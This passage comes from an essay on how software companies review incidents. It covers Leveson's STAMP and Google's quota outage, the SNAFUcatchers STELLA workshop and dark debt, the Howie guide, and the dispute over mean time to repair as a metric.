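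The correction is still useful, because good intentions are not enough. In Code for America's *From Accident to Investment*, a manager who had introduced blameless postmortems at two organisations recalls that many of them went well, but also realising, after reading Etsy's guide, that parts of the method worked against its aim. In *Reckoning With the Harm We Do*, DeVita (2023) returned to Allspaw's definition after ten years and looked for a "restorative" version, which starts from whom an incident hurt and what they need.

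### Leveson's designed controls

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, also rejects the single root cause, and Etsy quoted her on this when it released its guide. Her model, Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), treats an accident as a loss of control instead of a chain of events. A controller, which can be a person, a team or a program, acts on a process, receives feedback, and uses its own model of the process to decide what to do next. A thermostat next to a draughty window will overheat the room even if all its parts work, because its feedback is misleading.

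USENIX's *Constraints and Controls* (2020) applied Leveson's ideas to SRE, and Google later took them up. In *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, Falzone and Treynor Sloss (2024) explain that some losses, such as privacy breaches, must never happen, so it is not enough to make them rare and recover quickly. They also criticise Google's postmortems for sentences such as those saying that a bug "combined with insufficient rate limits" took thousands of servers offline. The workbook had summed up the disk-erasing outage in almost the same words. Falzone and Treynor Sloss ask whether such an outage begins when the servers go offline, when somebody changes the limits, when a programmer introduces the bug, or when engineers first automate the work. They conclude, as Cook did, that the choice of starting point is subjective.

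Their main example is an outage from 2021. A Google program reduces the computing quota of any service that consistently uses less than its share. It received wrong figures for a critical service and calculated a quota far below what the service needed. The program delayed the reduction for several weeks so that somebody could object, but nobody had set it up to notify anyone. The reduction then took effect and caused a significant outage. During those weeks the system was in what Leveson calls a hazard state, in which no loss has occurred yet but one will if circumstances are bad enough. Engineers who look for hazard states may have weeks to act instead of seconds.

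In *The Case of the Misnamed Cities*, Barroso (2026) applied both kinds of analysis to one Google Maps incident. Some city names in US Census data include the word "balance", as in "Indianapolis city (balance)", and Maps started showing it to users. A conventional analysis found two root causes. Google's checking tool could not detect wrong names, and Google's policy did not tell the specialists which states to sample, so they missed the six states with misnamed cities. The repairs included automatic checks and a review of prominent cities.

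Barroso then used CAST, Leveson's method for investigating accidents, to find out why the team responsible for the policy had thought it adequate. Earlier datasets had been uniform across the country, and the team had never before imported city information from the census. This explanation is a second story, although Barroso did not use the term. Barroso also pointed out that even if the specialists had found the wrong names, managers could have overruled them and published the data, so the missed states do not fully explain the incident.

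Leveson and Cook disagree about where to put the effort. She wants engineers to identify unsafe actions in advance and design controls that prevent them. In a 2020 paper on what she calls Safety-III, she criticised Hollnagel for misrepresenting what safety engineers do and for relying too much on people's ability to adapt. Falzone and Treynor Sloss report that her method of finding hazards in advance took a few engineer-weeks for each system and identified hundreds of dangerous scenarios, but they do not estimate how many would have become outages. Cook's distinction between the system as imagined and the system as found also applies to her method, because engineers have to diagram the controls and feedback before analysing them, and the diagram may be wrong.

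Google still uses root cause analysis (RCA). It describes itself as "exploring" STAMP, and one of Barroso's slides from March 2026 reads "25+ years of RCA and nothing else". But the third chapter of the company's new book, *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition*, a complete rewrite published in October, is about safety engineering. Beyer, Jones and colleagues (2026) begin the chapter with a day in 2019 when people could find hardly any places in Japan on Google Maps. They call the postmortem very good, with a clear and complete explanation, but argue that engineers also need ways to anticipate incidents.

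Cook and Leveson would probably have recommended the same fix for the quota program. In Leveson's terms, the program lacked feedback to the people who could have cancelled the reduction. In his Velocity talk, Cook had asked designers to show operators what state a system is in, so that they can work out what will happen next.

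## The Learning From Incidents community and the evidence for its approach

Around 2015 Cook left Stockholm and returned to Ohio State University, where he had begun his research. Woods had invited him to help start a partnership between safety researchers and software companies, which Woods planned with Allspaw and other DevOps leaders. The move let Cook study software engineers, whom he had told about pumps and hospitals at Velocity. It also let him treat patients again part-time, according to Adaptive Capacity Labs.

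The partnership took the name SNAFUcatchers. "SNAFU" is Second World War military slang for "situation normal, all fouled up", and the SNAFU Snatchers were a group of flying-boat crews who rescued downed airmen in the Pacific. In his 2018 talk in London, Cook said that the flying boats needed the support of a whole organisation that expected planes to come down. He wanted software companies to prepare for outages in the same way.

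### Three incidents and a snowstorm

The first companies to join were Etsy, IBM and the stock exchange IEX. Over about a year, the Ohio State researchers spent weeks at the companies' offices, watching engineers handle and review incidents. In March 2017, about 20 people met in New York for a two-day workshop that Etsy sponsored. A winter storm called Stella stranded the visitors for an extra night, and they named the workshop after it.

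Each company brought one incident of its choice that it had already reviewed. According to the SNAFUcatchers report, one team presented its incident while the other two asked questions. The outsiders often asked why the company did things in a particular way, which colleagues seldom ask each other. On the second day, the group looked for common themes.

At one company, engineers wanted a single new server for testing. The installation failed because of an incompatible version of Apache, the program that delivers web pages, so they changed the instructions for building servers to force the newest version. An automatic process that checked those instructions every ten minutes began installing the new version on several hundred other servers, where Apache failed to start. Servers failed in stages, and the engineers had to work out how many they could lose while they looked for the problem. They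 had also lost some of their monitoring tools, which depended on Apache. The site stayed up because the update process was broken on a few servers, which were still running the old version.

At another company, a server became so slow that simple commands took minutes. Logstash, a program that collected the server's log messages, had almost stopped accepting them, and the messages were backing up. The company had installed a tool that recorded every command an engineer typed, partly to supply timelines for postmortems. The tool tried to write each command to the blocked log, so every attempt to investigate stalled. The engineers considered stopping Logstash only late in the response, and doing so solved the problem.

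The remaining incident disabled a service for building and testing code, which engineers would normally have used to make the repair, but they had prepared a fallback. SNAFUcatchers call these circular dependencies "strange loops" and found them in all three cases.

The other themes were postmortems, blame, the effort of coordination, better displays and "dark debt". An expert who joins late may solve the problem, but somebody has to stop working on it to brief them. The report distinguishes between tracing an outcome to a person and penalising that person. Many companies that call their reviews blameless have only given up the penalties, which are harder to give up after an expensive failure.

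Dark debt takes its name from dark matter and contrasts with technical debt, the future work that programmers take on when they choose a quick solution over a clean one. Programmers can see technical debt in the code and remove it by rewriting. Dark debt lies in the interactions between distant parts of a system, and nobody can recognise it until something goes wrong. SNAFUcatchers attribute ten public failures to it, including those at Knight Capital in 2012 and Delta in 2016, but do not analyse them individually. They say no specific countermeasure exists. To critics who might propose better design, code review and testing, they reply that the builders of the failed systems had already used such methods.

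That reply is based only on the failures. Nobody knows how many dangerous interactions reviewers and testers found in time, and Google uses a hazard analysis borrowed from Leveson to search for them deliberately. "Dark debt" is a reasonable name for the interactions such a search misses, but a company cannot tell in advance how many there will be.

The study covers only three incidents, so it can show that something happens but not how often. The companies picked incidents that their engineers had contained, so it provides little evidence about responses that failed. The researchers also started with a theory from Cook's treatise and present all three incidents as examples of the failures it describes. It is hard to imagine an incident that they would have counted against it. The study is more useful as a description of work under pressure. For example, the engineers relied on typed commands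 and raw logs more than on their sophisticated monitoring displays. Other companies can check their own records for the same pattern.

### What engineers can see

Cook and Allspaw both built later talks around the report's "line of representation", which consists of the screens, keyboards and other devices people use to interact with a computer system. The code, the servers and the tools for testing and deploying software are below the line, and the people are above it. Nobody sees the software run, so engineers infer what is happening from graphs, logs and replies to their commands, and act by typing into another representation.

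Each engineer therefore depends on a mental model of the system, which is always incomplete and goes out of date as the system changes. The report opens with "Woods' theorem", the idea that any one person's model rapidly becomes less accurate as the system grows more complex. It is a generalisation from research, not a mathematical theorem.

In *How Do We Talk to Each Other?*, Jones describes an outage that fits it well. A company had replaced its homegrown system for turning features on and off and had emailed all its engineers to stop using the old one. After a month in which nobody could release code, a developer made a mistake and tried to undo it by entering a number in the old system. The number was too large for the programming language Java to handle, and everything went down. Jones found that the newer engineers all knew about the replacement, while most of the long-serving ones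 did not. The team responsible did not know that the old system was still running.

In London, Cook went further and concluded that an incident occurs in the mind of the person looking at the representation, not below the line. This is hard to accept literally, because Apache would have failed to start even if nobody had been watching. It makes more sense as a point about definitions, since somebody has to decide that a slow page is an incident. The idea also qualifies his request at Velocity to open the black boxes, because an engineer who opens one gets a better representation of what is inside but still does not see it directly.

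Reviewers can therefore use an incident to find where people's models are wrong. Cook called incidents "untyped pointers", a programming term for references to a place in memory that don't indicate what kind of data is there. An incident likewise shows reviewers where to look, but they have to find out what the problem is. At the company with the Apache failure, reviewers could correct the build instructions and still leave their colleagues believing that a change to one server cannot affect the rest.

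### A consultancy, a community and a product

Allspaw presented the study in a 2017 talk in San Francisco, which IT Revolution published that year as *How Your Systems Keep Running Day After Day*. He called blamelessness necessary but not sufficient, because a company can make it safe to talk and still learn very little. He wanted reviews to let people compare their mental models, for instance by having a veteran explain what they had assumed everybody knew. He did not want everyone to leave with the same model, since they would then share the same blind spots. He also wanted reviewers to ask what had kept an incident from getting worse. If someone had phoned a colleague named Lisa for help, for example, the company should know how much it depends on her before she takes another job.

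Allspaw urged his listeners to share the report at work, then announced Adaptive Capacity Labs, a consulting and training business that he and Cook started with some help from Woods. He promised a competitive advantage to companies that learned well from incidents, but offered no comparison of companies to support this. The people best placed to explain the research now also earned money from companies that accepted it. The report was free, and Adaptive Capacity Labs estimates that about 20,000 people have read it. By 2018, Salesforce, New Relic and KeyBank had joined the consortium.

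Jones, who had worked at Netflix and Slack, founded the Learning From Incidents community. Laura Maguire, a researcher at Jones's company Jeli, recalls on thoughtbot's podcast *Giant Robots Smashing Into Other Giant Robots* that Jones started it as a group on the chat service Slack with Allspaw, the engineer Lorin Hochstein and others. On another podcast, Heavybit's *Learning from Incidents with Laura Maguire of Jeli*, Maguire traces the group to people who had attended the master's programme in human factors and system safety at Lund University in Sweden, where Allspaw had also studied. A conference later brought the software engineers and safety researchers together for the first time to exchange stories about incidents.

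The community also had a website, and *Authors & Acknowledgements*, by Maguire, Jones and Huerta Granda, dates Jones's introductory post there to 25 November 2019. That page is part of Howie, a guide to reviewing incidents whose name is short for "how we got here". Jones announced the guide's free release on 8 December 2021. In *The Howie Guide* (2021), on the blog Surfing Complexity, Hochstein welcomed it because engineers had plenty of research papers but little practical advice, and the best source of that advice, Etsy's guide, covers only the review meeting. Hochstein had helped start the community and had commented on the guide before publication, so he was not a disinterested critic.

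Most of the work in a Howie review happens before the meeting. One person leads the investigation, gathers chat messages and other records, and analyses them to decide whom to interview and what to ask. The original edition, *Howie the Post Incident Guide*, has 17 pages on analysis and interviews. The investigator then writes up the initial findings in a "calibration document" and sends it to the participants so that nothing in the meeting surprises them. At the meeting, the group goes over what happened and, in PagerDuty's sample agenda, two to five themes from the interviews. The group can discuss repairs at the end or in a separate meeting. The investigator then completes and distributes a report.

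A full investigation takes time, and Maguire, Jones and Huerta Granda accept in *The Howie Guide to Post-Incident Investigations* that many investigators have little time. They advise saving the full process for severe or very public incidents and substantial near misses. Other teams can use only the parts they need.

Jeli sold software for the same work. Jones told Changelog that it combined a company's Slack conversations with its alerts and information about its staff. PagerDuty, which sells a service for alerting engineers to incidents, bought Jeli in 2023 and now hosts the guide. PagerDuty's *Basic Post-Incident Review Tutorial* allows 30 to 60 minutes to prepare for a meeting. The software generates a report from the chat channel, and the user then adds a timeline, some questions and a preliminary list of repairs. Many teams will find this easier to keep up than a round of interviews,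 but they list repairs before discussing what happened, which Etsy's facilitators tried to prevent.

### What remains in 2025 and 2026

Howie's references now mark the posts from the Learning From Incidents website as "retired". Similar work continues at the Resilience in Software Foundation, which runs a Slack group, discussions of research papers and training in methods such as functional resonance analysis, the technique Cook recommended at Velocity. Its president, Colette Alexander, also studied at Lund and led a session at SREcon, a conference for reliability engineers, on 26 March 2026, according to *AMA with Colette Alexander*. During SREcon, the foundation also held an evening event with incident.io, a vendor of incident-management software. The page for *Nightcap Networking with RISF & incident.io @ SREcon* lists 67 attendees.

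Cook's work is still read. In January 2026, Alexander and Byrum devoted an episode of *This is Fine!*, a podcast on resilience engineering, to "Going solid", his 2005 paper with Rasmussen. In their notes, they call his Velocity talk on the boundary model a classic. They also say they always recommend Howie.

The community has begun to apply the line of representation to artificial intelligence. In February 2026, Alexander and Byrum published a discussion of coding with AI, with Allspaw and Woods among the guests, and linked to Cook's article on the line. Their notes suggest that AI makes it harder for people who know they lack a skill to acquire it, while experts have to spell out what they normally do without thinking. If engineers update their mental models by working on a system, handing that work to AI could leave those models out of date. Jones had similarly argued in 2023 that generative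 AI can help with incident reviews but should not replace the thinking, because people improve by doing it. These arguments are based on experience and are not supported by measurements.

### Do the reviews work?

In 2018 Cook told the London audience that most companies held reviews, but that people regarded them as chores and usually only the four who could not get out of them attended. He said companies practised "microfracture repair", fixing one broken thing and moving on, and learned virtually no deep lessons. He blamed the pace of incidents, which left no time for anything else.

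He also challenged a central DevOps belief that if engineers release small changes quickly, a bad one will fail immediately and they can return to the previous version. Cook said the latest release accounted for fewer than half of the incidents his group saw, though he gave no count. Returning to the previous version would not help with the others, but it is still useful if it resolves nearly half of incidents.

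The engineers at the STELLA workshop were more positive about reviews. They all agreed that postmortems were essential and led to technical and organisational improvements. They may have counted the small repairs that Cook dismissed, and their companies took reviews unusually seriously. But the researchers found much that supports Cook's verdict. Reviews at these companies concentrated on technical details and rarely considered staffing or pressure to produce. After large losses, some reviews became staged events at which people avoided certain topics. Companies stored their reports in libraries that hardly anybody used, and one person called the collection a "write-only memory".

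Dissatisfaction seems to be widespread. *Incident Review and Postmortem Best Practices*, an article in The Pragmatic Engineer, draws on conversations with dozens of engineers, none of whom was fully happy with how their company handled incidents. These conversations show that the usual approach disappoints people, but not that a longer review would do better.

Jones offers the closest thing to a comparison, describing a partly fictionalised incident at an online retailer that two people reviewed separately. Customers had trouble searching for products for 20 minutes. An engineer who had worked on the incident filled in the standard template, noted that an alert had been broken, and listed three actions: fix the bug, fix the alert and check the other alerts. Jones points out that these actions would suit almost any incident in the industry.

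An engineer from outside the team then studied the chat records. In the preceding weeks, a rushed project had set off repeated false alerts, some at night, and the tired search team had changed the software to silence them. That change probably explains why nobody received a warning. Managers who know this can change other things besides the alert, such as the schedule of the next project.

The second review is clearly more informative. But Jones chose the example and ran a company that sold software for such reviews, and a better explanation does not guarantee fewer or shorter outages. A company with hundreds of incidents a year could test directly whether long reviews improve people's mental models by assigning incidents at random to short or long reviews, then asking engineers who had not been involved to predict how the affected systems would behave. The results would provide less evidence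 about large outages, which are too rare for most companies to compare.

### The dispute over mean time to repair

Many managers judge their incident response by mean time to repair, the average time from the start of an incident to its resolution. Cook dismissed the figure and told a story to explain why. He had asked a team in the SNAFUcatchers study for its time to repair, and the team said it had fixed that morning's incident in 37 minutes. When he asked what had happened, the team began its account a couple of weeks earlier, when the system had started to behave strangely.

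Suppose the team had nine other incidents that month, each lasting 30 minutes. The average for all ten is about 31 minutes if the clock for Cook's incident starts that morning and about 34 hours if it starts two weeks earlier, even though the engineers did the same work.

A fixed rule, such as starting the clock when the first customer notices a problem, would make the figures more consistent, but they would no longer include the two weeks in which somebody might have caught the fault early.

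A consistent rule does not remove the statistical problem. In Google's *This is Fine! with Colette Alexander and Clint Byrum* (2026), recorded at SREcon, Byrum cites simulations by Štěpán Davidovič and says that companies cannot change the average enough for the difference to mean anything. As a rough illustration, suppose a company has 100 incidents a year, and a few very long ones make the standard deviation of their durations twice the mean. If the company then shortens every incident by 10%, the difference between the two yearly averages has a standard error of about 27% of the original mean, so there is roughly a one in three chance that the average will rise despite the improvement. The company would need more than 5,000 incidents a year to detect the change reliably. If it halved every duration, however, the average would almost certainly fall even with only 100 incidents a year. The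 argument therefore applies to using the average to judge modest improvements, but not to every use of it.

Alexander's simpler objection is that one incident can last three weeks and hardly affect the business, while another does serious damage in ten minutes. She was upset that a keynote at the conference had brought the measure back, and Byrum called the measure a zombie. He still credited Nicole Forsgren's research, including the book *Accelerate*, with shaping his understanding of the field. The book treats the time a team takes to restore service as one of four measures of its performance, which helps to explain why people still use it.

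Managers want numbers because someone responsible for fifty teams cannot read every review and has to decide which teams need help. Atlassian, which sells incident-management software, recommends setting measurable severity levels and requiring a postmortem above a certain level. Such a rule would have been useful after the outage with the oversized number, which nobody at the company wanted to discuss because the people involved were embarrassed. But it might have missed the retailer's search problem, which was brief and affected few customers.

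Tracked repairs have a similar advantage, because a manager can check whether a team has finished one much more easily than whether engineers understand their system better. Maguire and colleagues think the industry has put too much effort into reducing errors and too little into gaining insight. They want reviews to supply the context that metrics lack, but do not ask companies to give up the metrics. Facilitators at the STELLA workshop complained that pressure to produce repairs cut their analysis short. One of the companies had responded by holding two meetings about ten days apart, the first to work out what had happened and the second to decide what to fix.
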